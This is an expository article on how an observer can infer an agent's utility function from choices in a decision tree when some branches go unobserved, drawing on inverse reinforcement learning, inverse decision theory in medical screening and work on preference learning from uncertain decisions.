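# Inferring an agent's utility function from a partly observed decision tree

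## What is the observer trying to infer, and from what?

A utility function assigns a number to every outcome a decision can lead to, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent values more. An observer usually can't see this function directly, so they have to infer it from behaviour. They watch what the agent (a person, a firm or a piece of software) chooses, then work out which utility functions would have made those choices the best ones available.

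Choices usually come in sequences, and one run through a sequence shows only part of what the agent was prepared to do. Suppose someone joins a start-up mainly because of what she would do if a larger company bought it, and the start-up fails in its first year. An observer sees her join but never sees what she would have done after a buyout. To infer her values from her career, the observer has to reason about that unseen decision.

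### Where the problem comes from

Economists inferred preferences from choices long before computer scientists did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes "revealed preference theory" as the view that a preference is just a pattern of choice or a disposition to choose. According to the same entry, most philosophers and decision theorists take a preference to be a judgment that one option is better than another, and think that this judgment explains the choice. The dispute matters less here than one might expect, because an agent can have dispositions or judgments about choices it has never faced.

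AI researchers took up the problem around 2000. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, trace inverse reinforcement learning, the task of recovering an agent's reward function from demonstrations of its behaviour, to Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*. Ng and Russell followed in 2000 with *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Chajewska, Koller and Ormoneit (2001) worked with decision trees in *Learning an Agent's Utility Function by Observing Behavior*. Nielsen and Jensen (2004), in *Learning a decision maker's utility function from (possibly) inconsistent behavior*, wrote that methods for learning utilities had received only limited attention in computer science. Econometricians had their own models of sequential choice, known as dynamic discrete choice, and O'Briant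 describes the two literatures as sharing an aim while developing largely in parallel.

Inverse reinforcement learning, the AI version of the problem, is distinctive because it deals with sequences of decisions. Work on preference elicitation typically deals with single-step decisions, as AIhub's *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) points out.

### Trees, paths and strategies

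A decision tree lays out a whole sequential problem in advance. Benabbou and Perny's *Adaptive Elicitation of Preferences under Uncertainty in Sequential Decision Making Problems* uses the usual notation: squares for decision nodes, where the agent chooses, circles for chance nodes, where the next branch is random with given probabilities, and final outcomes at the tips of the branches. Each run through the tree follows one path from the first node (the root) to an outcome.

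A strategy specifies much more than a path. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defines it as a specification of what the agent does at every choice node in the tree, including nodes the agent will never reach. Benabbou and Perny use a narrower notion, a policy, which leaves out any node that the agent's own earlier choices have made irrelevant. A policy is enough for their purpose because they want to advise a decision maker, who doesn't need advice about choices they will never face. An observer needs the wider notion, because what the agent would have done at those nodes may be good evidence about its values.

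Once the agent's strategy is fixed, only nature's moves are uncertain, so a tree and a strategy together determine a lottery, which is a list of final outcomes with a probability for each. The lottery's expected utility is the sum of its outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. An agent that maximises expected utility follows a strategy whose lottery has an expected utility at least as high as that of any other available lottery.

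The standard way to find such a strategy is backward induction. You start at a last decision node, pick the option with the highest expected utility, and write that number next to the node. The number is the node's continuation value, the utility the agent can expect from there onward if it chooses well. You then treat the node as an outcome with that utility, step back to the decision before it, and repeat until you reach the root. Treating a node as an outcome is legitimate for an expected utility maximiser because, as Tarsney notes, such an agent has a fixed ranking of subtrees. The ranking does not depend on the alternatives to a subtree, the rest of the tree, or how the agent got there.

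### What the numbers mean

A ranking of outcomes alone would not be enough for any of this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two even-odds gambles, one over prizes with utilities 2 and 4, the other over prizes with utilities 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first gamble looks better. But if the numbers represent only the order of the prizes, the 5 could just as well be a 10. The averages would then be 3 and 5, and the second gamble would look better.

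Gambles also solve this problem, an idea that goes back to Frank Ramsey and then to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Suppose a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, and is indifferent between a holiday in Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff has utility 1, Bangkok must have utility 3/4. If we instead set Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok gets 4, which is still three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff.

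Both scales describe the same traveller, and this holds in general. Multiplying every utility by a positive constant *c* and adding a constant *d* changes the expected utility of every lottery from *E* to *cE* + *d*, because the probabilities in a lottery sum to 1. This preserves the order of the lotteries and therefore the agent's choices, so even an observer who saw every choice could not tell the two utility functions apart. The observer may therefore choose the zero point and the unit freely. The usual convention, which Benabbou and Perny adopt, puts the worst outcome at 0 and the best at 1. It assumes that the observer already knows which outcomes are the best and the worst, and that the agent is not indifferent between them.

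No such scale can measure absolute levels of utility or support comparisons between agents. A utility of 3/4 places Bangkok relative to the other two cities, but the traveller could find all three wonderful or all three dreary. Two people with identical utilities on the 0-to-1 scale may also care to very different degrees about the difference between the best and worst options.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent has a utility function in this sense exactly when its preferences over lotteries meet four conditions. The agent can compare any two lotteries, and its comparisons never form a cycle. Any outcome ranked between two others is exactly as good as some lottery over those two. Mixing the same third lottery into two lotteries, with the same probability, never reverses their order. Backward induction relies mainly on this last condition, called independence, because it lets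 the agent settle a later choice without considering what might have happened instead.

### The example tree

The following tree is about the smallest that has a branch an observer might miss. It has three final outcomes: the best, with utility 1; the worst, with utility 0; and a middle outcome M, with utility *x* between 0 and 1. The observer knows everything about the agent's values except *x*.

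At the root, the agent picks *a* or *b*. Option *a* leads to a chance node, which gives the worst outcome with probability 1/2 and otherwise takes the agent to a second decision node, N. At N, the agent can choose M for certain or a fair coin flip between the best and worst outcomes. Option *b* involves no further decision and gives the best outcome with probability 3/16, M with probability 1/4, and the worst with probability 9/16.

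| What the agent does | Best | M | Worst | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a*, then M at N | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | *x*/2 |
| *a*, then the coin flip at N | 1/4 | 0 | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| *b* | 3/16 | 1/4 | 9/16 | 3/16 + *x*/4 |

(By Tarsney's definition there are four strategies here, since an agent that picks *b* still has some plan or disposition for N. Two of the four produce the same lottery, hence three rows.)

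At N the sure thing is worth *x* and the coin flip is worth 1/2, so the continuation value of N is max(*x*, 1/2). Option *a* leads to N half the time and otherwise yields nothing, so it is worth half of max(*x*, 1/2). Option *b* is worth 3/16 + *x*/4.

Anyone who knows *x* can calculate which option the agent will choose. If *x* = 0.6, the agent would take M at N, so *a* is worth 0.3. Option *b* is worth 0.1875 + 0.15 = 0.3375, so the agent picks *b*. If *x* = 0.9, *a* is worth 0.45 and *b* is worth 0.4125, so the agent picks *a*. The observer has to infer *x* from the agent's choice.

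If the observer saw the agent choose at node N, they would learn whether the agent values *x* above or below 1/2, or at exactly 1/2 if the agent was indifferent. The choice at N is the λ = 1/2 case of a question in Benabbou and Perny's method for eliciting utilities. In that method, people compare a guaranteed outcome with a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability λ and the worst otherwise. Anyone who takes the guaranteed outcome values it at λ or more, and anyone who takes the gamble values it at λ or less.

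### What the observer may not see

In *Learning Utility Functions by Imputing*, Hansen, Lok and Poulsen (2005) call a strategy fully observed if the observer has seen the agent's decision in every situation the problem allows, and partially observed otherwise. In the example tree, full observation means seeing the choices at both the root and N. The observer can miss the choice at N for quite different reasons.

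The agent may instead pick *b*, in which case it does not reach N. If its utilities and the tree stay the same, and it is not indifferent at the root, it will pick *b* on every later run too, so watching longer does not help. The choice is still evidence about N, because the agent passed up a 50% chance of getting there.

The agent may instead pick *a* and get the worst outcome from the chance node, which ends the run before it reaches N. Because the agent accepted the gamble that can lead to N, repeated runs would probably reach it. The probability of missing N in all five of five independent runs with option *a* is 1/32, compared with 1/2 in a single run.

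The agent may also have reached N and chosen there without the observer seeing it. Later events can sometimes reveal such a hidden choice. If the observer sees *a* at the root and the best outcome at the end, the agent must have chosen the coin flip at N, because no other route leads from *a* to the best outcome. If the observer sees *a* and then the worst outcome, the agent may or may not have reached N. For an agent that would flip the coin at N, a third of such runs pass through N.

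From here on, we assume the observer sees every step the agent takes, so the only gaps are the branches the agent didn't visit. Because nothing happened on those branches, the observer has to infer what the agent would have done there.

### What the observer takes for granted

Hansen and colleagues assume that the observer knows everything about the agent's decision problem except the utilities. This includes the shape of the tree and the probabilities, which the agent is also assumed to believe. If the agent believes different probabilities, its choice may reveal nothing about its utilities. Suppose the agent thought that *a* leads to N with probability 0.9 instead of 1/2. Option *a* would then be worth at least 0.45 to it, whatever *x* is, while *b* can never be worth more than 0.4375. The agent would pick *a* regardless of *x*, so its choice would carry no information about *x*. Some theorems,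 the best known being Leonard Savage's, show that a sufficiently rich set of preferences determines both an agent's probabilities and its utilities. But Savage's agent has preferences over every conceivable assignment of outcomes to states of the world, and one walk through a small tree reveals far too few preferences for such a theorem to apply.

The observer also assumes that the agent's utilities do not change. Ulysses has his crew tie him to the mast because he foresees that the sirens' song will change what he wants. An observer who assumed his preferences were stable would have to conclude that he liked being tied up at least as much as sailing home free. Hansen and colleagues do allow for agents that change. They point out that if an agent acts differently in the same situation on two occasions, either the two actions have equal expected utility or the agent's behaviour has changed.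 They rule out agents that are themselves trying to learn the observer's utilities, since the two could end up predicting each other's predictions without end.

Finally, the observer assumes that the agent is rational, meaning that it maximises expected utility at every node, visited or not. Tarsney calls expected utility maximisation "undeniably a substantive assumption", though one about how the agent pursues its goals, not what they are, since it is compatible with any ranking of the outcomes. The assumption lets the observer write max(*x*, 1/2) for the value of a node where nobody has seen the agent choose.

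Now the case itself. The agent picks *a*. Chance gives the worst outcome, and the agent never gets to N. What is *x*?

The bad luck had probability 1/2 whatever the agent valued, so it provides no evidence about the agent's utilities. All the evidence is in the choice of *a* over *b*, which implies that half of max(*x*, 1/2) is at least 3/16 + *x*/4. The maximum complicates the inference because it represents the choice at N, and an agent might have picked *a* in the hope of getting either M or the coin flip there.

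## What would the observer learn from seeing the whole strategy?

If the observer can read a complete strategy that the agent really would follow, they know what the agent would do at N. They can then replace the maximum at N with either *x* or 1/2, depending on the strategy, and the choice at the root becomes a comparison between two ordinary lotteries.

Reading the strategy is the best case: no number of runs through this tree could teach the observer more about *x*.

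### One inequality for each rejected option

Hansen and colleagues begin, as backward induction does, with the last decisions. Write *u*(B), *u*(M) and *u*(W) for the utilities of the best outcome, M and the worst outcome. An agent that takes M at N must expect at least as much utility from M as from the coin flip:

*u*(M) ≥ ½ *u*(B) + ½ *u*(W)

Every other choice yields inequalities of the same kind. For each outcome *o*, let *p*(*o*) be its probability under the option the agent chose and *r*(*o*) its probability under an option the agent rejected. Then

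the sum over all outcomes of [*p*(*o*) − *r*(*o*)] × *u*(*o*) ≥ 0.

Each rejected option gives one such inequality, so a choice among five options yields four. The observer knows all the probabilities, so each unknown utility is multiplied only by a known number, and the inequalities are therefore linear.

Once the observer has dealt with N, they replace it with a chance node that leads to M with probability 1, and step back to the root. Option *a* now amounts to a half chance of M and a half chance of the worst outcome. If the agent picks *a* over *b*, the inequality is

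−3/16 *u*(B) + 1/4 *u*(M) − 1/16 *u*(W) ≥ 0.

With the best outcome at 1 and the worst at 0, this becomes *x* ≥ 3/4. In a longer tree, the observer would continue this way back to the root. The work stays manageable because the observer compares options at one node at a time, so a tree with ten two-way decision nodes gives only ten inequalities, even though it has 1,024 strategies.

The coefficients in the last inequality are −3/16, 4/16 and −1/16, which sum to zero. This is always the case, because each inequality subtracts one lottery from another and the probabilities in each lottery sum to 1. The inequalities therefore hold wherever the observer puts the zero point of the utility scale, and even a complete strategy determines neither the zero point nor the unit.

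The feasible set, meaning all the utility functions that satisfy the inequalities, is also convex. If two utility functions fit the strategy, so does any weighted average of them, because a weighted average of two nonnegative numbers is nonnegative. The set therefore has no holes and does not split into separate pieces, which can happen once the observer misses some choices. The observer can also use linear programming, a standard and fast technique, to find the highest and lowest possible value of any one utility.

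### The utility function that fits everything

A utility function that assigns every outcome the same utility satisfies all of these inequalities whatever the agent does, because each sum is then zero. An agent with this utility function is indifferent between all outcomes, so any choice is optimal for it.

An agent might pick an apple over a banana, a banana over a cherry and a cherry over an apple. The inequalities then require each fruit to have at least as much utility as the one it was picked over, so only functions that give all three the same utility satisfy them. Although the agent's choices look inconsistent, the observer can consistently explain them as indifference among the three fruits.

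Hansen and colleagues exclude the constant function by making the inequalities strict, so the chosen option must be better than the rejected one. No fixed utility function can then explain the fruit choices, so the observer learns that the agent isn't maximising one, or at least not one without ties. But real ties do occur. An agent with *x* = 1/2 is indifferent at N and might well take M. An observer using strict inequalities would then conclude that *x* is above 1/2, ruling out the true value.

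Fixing the best outcome at 1 and the worst at 0, as in the example tree, also rules out the constant function. It still allows ties, so the calculations here keep the weaker inequalities.

(In an appendix, Hansen and colleagues add that the boundaries of the inequalities meet only at constant functions, unless they coincide. This is true for three outcomes but fails for four. If an agent picks the first outcome over the second and the third over the fourth, the two boundaries also meet where the utilities are 1, 1, 0 and 0.)

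### Four strategies, four quarters

The example tree has four strategies, and each gives one inequality at N and one at the root.

| Strategy | From the choice at N | From the choice at the root | Feasible values of *x* |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a*, with the coin flip at N | *x* ≤ 1/2 | *x* ≤ 1/4 | 0 to 1/4 |
| *b*, with the coin flip at N | *x* ≤ 1/2 | *x* ≥ 1/4 | 1/4 to 1/2 |
| *b*, with M at N | *x* ≥ 1/2 | *x* ≤ 3/4 | 1/2 to 3/4 |
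| *a*, with M at N | *x* ≥ 1/2 | *x* ≥ 3/4 | 3/4 to 1 |

The strategies divide the range from 0 to 1 into quarters. Neighbouring quarters share an endpoint, where the agent is indifferent at one of the nodes and could follow either strategy.

The observer therefore learns only that *x* lies in an interval of width 1/4. Agents with *x* = 0.55 and *x* = 0.7 would both pick *b* and take M at N, so they would behave identically in this tree. If the observer guesses the middle of the interval, 0.625, they will be wrong by at most 1/8. A tree with more gambles would divide the range more finely. But any finite tree has finitely many strategies, while *x* could be any of infinitely many numbers, so some uncertainty about *x* would remain for most agents.

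In two of the four cases, the strategy also confirms the observer's assumption about which outcome the agent likes best. Suppose the observer fixes only *u*(W) = 0 and leaves *u*(B) open. An agent that picks *b* and would take M at N must have a *u*(M) between 1/2 and 3/4 of *u*(B). That is impossible if *u*(B) is negative, so the agent can't prefer the "worst" outcome to the "best" one. The same reasoning works for *b* with the coin flip. It fails for the two strategies that start with *a*. For example, an agent that picks *a* and then M might like M most and rank the other two outcomes in either order.

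An example from Hansen and colleagues has the same features on a slightly larger scale. It has three outcomes, with utilities *v*₁, *v*₂ and *v*₃. The agent first picks an option that leads to situation A with probability 0.75 and to situation B otherwise, rejecting one that leads to A with probability only 0.3. In each situation it then chooses between two lotteries over the three outcomes. In A, it picks probabilities of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5 over probabilities of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. Suppose the observer also sees it pick 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6 over 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 in B. The three inequalities are

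- −0.3*v*₁ + 0.2*v*₂ + 0.1*v*₃ > 0, from the choice in A;
- 0.2*v*₁ − 0.6*v*₂ + 0.4*v*₃ > 0, from the choice in B;
- −0.09*v*₁ + 0.135*v*₂ − 0.045*v*₃ > 0, from the first choice.

Together, the agent's choices imply that *v*₁ is the lowest utility, *v*₃ is the highest, and *v*₂ lies between one third and two thirds of the way from *v*₁ to *v*₃. If the agent had made the opposite choice in B, the order would be the same, but *v*₂ would lie in the top third of that range.

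### A strategy that anyone can read

Observers rarely see a person's whole strategy, but medical guidelines come close, because they specify what a doctor should do after each test result. Screening for precancerous cervical lesions, for example, starts with a Pap smear. If the result is positive, the doctor examines the cervix under magnification (a colposcopy). A positive colposcopy leads to a biopsy, and a positive biopsy leads to treatment.

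Swartz, Cox and colleagues (2004), in *Using Inverse Decision Theory to Determine a C/B Ratio for Screening*, assumed that this standard of care was optimal and asked what costs and losses would make it so, an approach they called inverse decision theory. They took the accuracy of the tests from the medical literature and a sample of 624 women, then worked backward through the sequence. The costs included money and the effects on patients.

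Their results were linear inequalities, like those above. Skipping the biopsy and treating every woman with a positive colposcopy would be better than the standard of care if the net loss from treating a healthy woman were less than 1.4 times the added cost of a biopsy. So anyone who thinks the standard is optimal must think that loss is at least 1.4 times the added cost of a biopsy. The inequality measures the loss relative to a biopsy because the strategy doesn't determine a unit. They also used linear programming over all the inequalities to derive a lower bound of 0.0862 on the ratio of costs to benefits, which was higher than earlier estimates of the ratio.

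The bounds depend on the assumption that the standard of care is optimal, and the researchers changed their minds about that. Swartz, Cox and colleagues (2006), in *Inverse decision theory*, used Bayesian estimates of the test probabilities and found evidence in favour of the standard. A year later, in *Inverse decision theory with applications to screening and diagnosis* (Davies, Cox and colleagues, 2007), the same five people judged that the standard was probably not optimal and that it would be better to biopsy every patient with a positive Pap smear.

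Davies and colleagues describe two uses for the method. If you trust the strategy, you can infer the losses from it. If you don't, you can work out which losses would justify it and judge whether they are reasonable, which requires some independent idea of what reasonable losses are. In the example tree, suppose an agent's strategy is *a* with M at N, which is optimal only if *x* is at least 3/4, but the observer has good independent reason to think that *x* is about 0.6. Then either the observer's other evidence is wrong or the agent isn't maximising expected utility, and the observer can't tell which from the strategy alone.

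### Why uncertain decisions reveal more

The observer can infer numerical information about utilities from a strategy only because the options involve chance. If every option had a guaranteed outcome, each inequality would compare just two utilities, and the observer would learn only how the agent ranks the outcomes.

The choice at N depends on how *x* compares with a single probability, 1/2. If the agent faced this choice many times, with a different probability of the best outcome each time, the observer could look for the probability at which the agent switched from M to the gamble. That probability would be *x*.

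Some people face this kind of variation every day at work. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) uses the example of an emergency doctor who has to decide whether to treat patients for a heart attack. Each patient's records and test results imply some probability *q* that the patient is having one. The doctor can err by treating a patient who isn't having a heart attack or by failing to treat one who is.

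Each of the four combinations of decision and truth has its own loss, but Laidlaw and Russell show that the doctor's choices depend on these losses only through a single number, *c*. This number is the extra loss from an unnecessary treatment divided by the sum of the extra losses from the two mistakes. On this scale, an unnecessary treatment has a loss of *c*, a missed heart attack has a loss of 1 − *c*, and a correct decision has a loss of zero. Treating a patient then has an expected loss of *c*(1 − *q*), and not treating has an expected loss of (1 − *c*)*q*, so treating is better whenever *q* is greater than *c*.

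A doctor who minimises expected cost therefore treats a patient when the probability of a heart attack is at least *c*. If she treats everyone whose risk is 10% or more and nobody below that, then *c* = 0.1, and she regards a missed heart attack as nine times as bad as an unnecessary treatment.

An observer who knows *q* for each patient can find *c* by looking for the switch. It must lie between the highest-risk patient she didn't treat and the lowest-risk patient she did. To be sure of an estimate within some margin *ε*, the observer needs to have seen at least one patient whose risk was just above *c* and one whose risk was just below it, both within *ε*. Laidlaw and Russell prove that the estimate is within *ε* with probability at least 1 − *δ* if the number of observed decisions is at least

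ln(2/*δ*) / (*p* × *ε*)

where *p* measures how densely patients' risks cluster around *c*. If the risks are spread evenly from 0 to 1, *p* is 1. The observer then needs 74 decisions to be 95% sure of getting *c* to within 0.05, and 369 to get it to within 0.01. If borderline patients are a tenth as common, the 74 becomes 738.

Laidlaw and Russell also prove a lower bound that depends on *p* and *ε* in the same way, so no method could do fundamentally better. In the 74-decision case, the bound means that no method can guarantee the same accuracy from only five decisions. The gap between 5 and 74 is wide, but halving *ε* doubles both numbers.

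If the doctor always knew who was having a heart attack, *q* would always be 0 or 1, and she would treat only the patients with *q* = 1, whatever she thought about the two mistakes. Laidlaw and Russell show that in this situation, for any *ε* below 1/4 and any method of estimating *c*, there is some value of *c* for which the estimate is off by *ε* or more at least half the time, however many decisions the method uses. In their example, nobody would quarantine a traveller who has a perfectly accurate negative test for a dangerous disease, so an observer learns nothing from that decision about how people weigh freedom against public health. The observer would learn much more from a decision about a traveller with some symptoms and no test result.

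Besides uncertainty, the observer needs a range of probabilities that includes some close to the agent's own threshold. If every patient in a hospital had a risk of exactly 50%, each decision would be as uncertain as possible, but the observer would learn only whether *c* was above or below 1/2. The example tree has the same limitation, since its gambles test *x* only at 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4.

An observer can also estimate *c* separately for different groups of patients. If a doctor starts treating insured patients at a lower risk than uninsured ones, she weighs the two mistakes differently for each group. Laidlaw and Russell propose this as a test of fairness.

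### Decision makers who overlook evidence

Laidlaw and Russell also consider doctors who don't use all the information in front of them. A busy doctor might look only at blood pressure and heart rate, but make the best decision she can from those. If the observer knows which information she uses, they can calculate each patient's risk from that information alone and look for the switch as before. The formula for the number of decisions stays the same, with *p* now measuring how densely these recalculated risks cluster around *c*.

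The observer can go badly wrong by assuming that the doctor uses all the available information. Suppose a patient's full records imply a risk of 60%, but his blood pressure and heart rate alone imply only 20%. The doctor looks only at those two measurements and doesn't treat him. An observer who thinks the doctor has read the full records will conclude that *c* is at least 0.6, and so that she minds unnecessary treatment more than missed heart attacks. Her decision actually implies only that *c* is at least 0.2.

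If the observer doesn't know which information the doctor ignores, they must also infer that from her decisions, which takes more data. For small *ε*, the number of decisions that Laidlaw and Russell require grows with 1/*ε*² instead of 1/*ε*, so halving the margin of error roughly quadruples the number. The number also grows with the variety of decision rules the doctor might be using, but when she relies on only a few pieces of information, it grows only with the logarithm of the number of pieces available.

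This result needs a further condition. Roughly, if a rule based on other information could almost reproduce the doctor's decisions, the same must hold for the decisions she would make with a slightly different *c*. Laidlaw and Russell give a case in which the condition fails and the observer cannot determine *c* from any amount of data.

All of these results assume that the observer knows the probabilities behind each decision, which Laidlaw and Russell admit is rare in practice. They also assume that the doctor makes the best decision possible with the information she uses. If the observer assumes only that her decisions are close to the best, even unlimited data won't identify *c*.

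For example, suppose patients' risks are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and a doctor with *c* = 0.4 starts treating at 0.3 instead of 0.4. Her expected cost per patient rises from 0.12 to 0.125, or about 4%. An observer who sees the switch at 0.3 and allows for an excess cost of up to 0.005 can conclude only that *c* is between 0.2 and 0.4. The doctor might therefore think a missed heart attack is anywhere from four times as bad as an unnecessary treatment (*c* = 0.2) to one and a half times as bad (*c* = 0.4).

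## Why do unvisited branches make the inference harder?

Someone who knows the agent's whole strategy can replace the maximum at N with *x* or 1/2, but an observer who has only seen the agent pick *a* and then get the worst outcome can't.

### One choice, two explanations

The agent picked *a*, so

½ max(*x*, 1/2) ≥ 3/16 + *x*/4.

The larger of two numbers reaches a given level whenever either of them does. The inequality therefore holds if *x*/2 ≥ 3/16 + *x*/4, which means *x* is at least 3/4, or if 1/4 ≥ 3/16 + *x*/4, which means *x* is at most 1/4. So *x* lies between 0 and 1/4 or between 3/4 and 1.

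Option *a* lets the agent choose between a 1/2 chance of M and a 1/4 chance of the best outcome. Option *b* combines a 1/4 chance of M with a 3/16 chance of the best outcome. An agent that cares little for M picks *a* for the higher chance of the best outcome, while one that values M highly picks it for the higher chance of M. An agent in between prefers *b*. At *x* = 1/2, for example, *b* is worth 5/16 and *a* only 1/4.

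The observer has ruled out half of the original range, but *x* could still be as low as 0 or as high as 1. Averaging two values that fit the agent's choice can also give one that doesn't, as 0.1 and 0.9 give 0.5. If the observer started out thinking that all values of *x* were equally likely, their expected value for *x* after seeing *a* would also be 0.5, which they know is wrong. Any guess that does fit the choice could be off by 3/4 or more, whereas the full strategy would let the observer guarantee an error of at most 1/8.

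### Filling in the strategy in every possible way

A completion is a full strategy that agrees with everything the observer saw and fills in the rest. A utility function is feasible exactly when at least one completion is optimal under it.

To see why, start with a feasible utility function. Go through the unvisited nodes by backward induction and fill in a best choice at each. The observed choices were already optimal, so the result is a completion that is optimal throughout. Conversely, if some completion is optimal under a utility function, then the observed choices, which belong to that completion, are optimal too. (Both steps use the assumption that the agent would also choose well at nodes it never reached, which a later section questions.)

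The feasible set is therefore the union of the feasible sets of all the completions. The observer can read the answers for the example tree off the four quarters that the four strategies produced:

| What the observer sees | Completions | Feasible values of *x* |
|---|---|---|
| *a*, then the worst outcome without reaching N | 2 | 0 to 1/4, or 3/4 to 1 |
| *a*, then M at N | 1 | 3/4 to 1 |
| *a*, then the coin flip at N | 1 | 0 to 1/4 |
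| *b* | 2 | 1/4 to 3/4 |

The rule also applies outside decision trees. *Inverse Optimization* (2021) surveys methods for working out what objective would make a given decision optimal. When the decision is only partly known, the survey defines the problem as looking for parameters under which at least one decision consistent with the known part is optimal.

Each completion is a full strategy, so its feasible set is convex, but a union of convex sets need not be convex. The first and last rows of the table each combine two quarters of the range, which are at opposite ends in one row and share an endpoint in the other.

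### Chosen options and rejected options

When the agent picks *b*, the maximum moves to the other side of the inequality:

3/16 + *x*/4 ≥ ½ max(*x*, 1/2).

A number that is at least as large as the maximum of two others must be at least as large as each of them, so *x* must be at least 1/4 and at most 3/4. The observer can infer this without knowing what the agent would have done at N. By turning down *a*, the agent also turned down every plan available at N, and each of those plans gives a linear inequality.

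The same thing happens in any tree. Suppose the unvisited nodes behind the chosen option allow several plans, with expected utilities *L*₁, *L*₂ and so on, and those behind a rejected option allow plans with expected utilities *R*₁, *R*₂ and so on. The choice then implies

max(*L*₁, *L*₂, …) ≥ max(*R*₁, *R*₂, …).

At least one plan behind the chosen option (*L*) has to match or beat every plan behind the rejected option (*R*). Each extra *R* plan adds a condition that must hold, so it can only shrink the feasible set of utility functions, which stays convex. Extra *L* plans add alternative explanations for the choice, so they can only enlarge the set and may split it.

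Plotted against *x*, the value of option *a* is flat up to *x* = 1/2 and then rises, while the value of *b* is a straight line. The line crosses the graph of *a* at 1/4 and 3/4 and lies above it in between. Being able to decide later always bends the graph this way, because a maximum of straight lines is convex. The flexible option is therefore most attractive to agents who strongly like or dislike M, and the fixed lottery is most attractive to agents in the middle.

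An unvisited node can split the set of feasible utility functions only if chance kept the agent from reaching it, not if the agent turned down the option that led there.

A rejected option may have a huge number of plans behind it, but the observer doesn't have to list them. They can give each unvisited node behind that option its own unknown number and require the number to be at least as large as the value of every option at the node. They then require the chosen option to be worth at least as much as the rejected one, using these numbers as the continuation values. For *b* in the example tree, this means finding a number *w* with

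*w* ≥ *x*, *w* ≥ 1/2 and 3/16 + *x*/4 ≥ *w*/2.

Such a *w* exists exactly when *x* is between 1/4 and 3/4. The number of inequalities grows in proportion to the size of the tree, and linear programming can handle them. The trick fails for the chosen option because *w* would then be on the larger side of the last inequality, so a solver could satisfy it for any *x* by making *w* big enough.

### When both options lead to the same situation

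Sometimes the agent could have reached the same unvisited situation through either option. In the two-situation example from Hansen and colleagues, both of the agent's first options can lead to A or B, but the one it picks makes A more likely. Suppose the agent then reaches A and makes its next choice there, so the observer never sees what it would choose at B.

In a decision tree, B after the chosen option and B after the rejected one are separate nodes, but everything that follows them is the same, so an expected utility maximiser gives them the same continuation value. Compared with the rejected option, the chosen one raises the probability of A by 0.45 and lowers the probability of B by the same amount. The agent must therefore value A at least as highly as B, so the lottery it took at A is at least as good as both lotteries available at B.

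Although chance kept the agent from reaching B, the feasible set is still connected. As before, the two possible choices at B put *v*₂ in the middle third or the top third of the range from *v*₁ to *v*₃. If the observer allows for ties, these join into a single range covering the top two thirds.

If the probabilities of B had been reversed, the unknown maximum would have counted in favour of the chosen option, and the observer would have had to work with inequalities joined by "or". The observer therefore has to check whether the agent's choice made the unvisited situation more or less likely. In the example tree, *a* raises the probability of N from 0 to 1/2.

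### An exact method that nobody ran

Hansen and colleagues describe an exact procedure called the "optimal method". The observer divides the possible utility functions into regions, one for each choice the agent might make at the unvisited node. In the example tree, the coin-flip region is *x* below 1/2 and the M region is *x* above 1/2. Within each region, the observer can write down linear inequalities as if they had seen the missing choice. They keep only the solutions that lie inside that region, then combine the remaining solutions from all the regions.

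The observer must throw away solutions outside the region. Suppose the agent picked *b*. In the coin-flip region, the choice at the root implies *x* ≥ 1/4, which on its own would allow *x* = 0.9. But an agent with *x* = 0.9 would take M at N and would have picked *a*.

Hansen and colleagues considered this method impractical and never implemented it. They used it as a standard for judging faster methods, since any utility function it returns is guaranteed to explain all the observed choices. They usually pick a single utility function by taking the centre of the largest sphere that fits inside the feasible set, and they note that this becomes much harder when linear inequalities no longer describe the set. In the example tree, the rule doesn't give a unique answer after *a* and an early loss, because the two intervals are equally wide and their centres, 1/8 and 7/8, are equally good.

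The method is slow because there are many ways to fill in the strategy at the unvisited nodes. With *k* unvisited nodes and two options at each, there are 2 to the power *k* completions. Suppose the observer sees one run through a tree in which every option leads to a two-way chance event, and each result leads to another two-way decision until the run ends.

| Decisions in the run | Unvisited decision nodes | Completions | Cases left after simplifying |
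|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 8 | 2 |
| 3 | 18 | 262,144 | 16 |
| 4 | 81 | about 2.4 × 10²⁴ | 2,048 |
| 5 | 336 | about 1.4 × 10¹⁰¹ | 67,108,864 |

The last column gives the number of cases when the observer uses the asymmetry between chosen and rejected options. In the tree with three decisions per run, 12 of the 18 unvisited nodes are behind rejected options, so the observer can handle them with extra inequalities. The other six allow 64 combinations of choices. Some of these differ only at nodes the agent would never reach given its earlier choices in the same plan, which leaves 16 different plans, each needing one linear program. This greatly reduces the number of cases, but six decisions per run would still produce more than 10¹⁷.

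The difficulty also depends on the number of unknown utilities. Suppose there are 18 unvisited nodes, each with a choice between two ordinary lotteries, and *x* is the only unknown. At each node, the agent switches from one lottery to the other at no more than one value of *x*. These switching points divide the range from 0 to 1 into at most 19 intervals, so the observer has to consider at most 19 combinations of choices instead of 262,144. With two unknown utilities, each node has at most one switching line, and 18 lines divide the plane into at most 172 regions. The exact method becomes impractical only when there are both many unvisited nodes and many unknown utilities.

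### Is there a shortcut?

Operations researchers have studied a more general version of this problem. In an ordinary optimisation problem, you know the objective and look for the best solution. In an inverse problem, you know the solution and look for an objective that makes it best. *On the Complexity of Inverse Mixed Integer Linear Optimization* (2021) recounts an earlier result that the inverse problem is solvable in polynomial time whenever the ordinary one is. (Polynomial time means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.)

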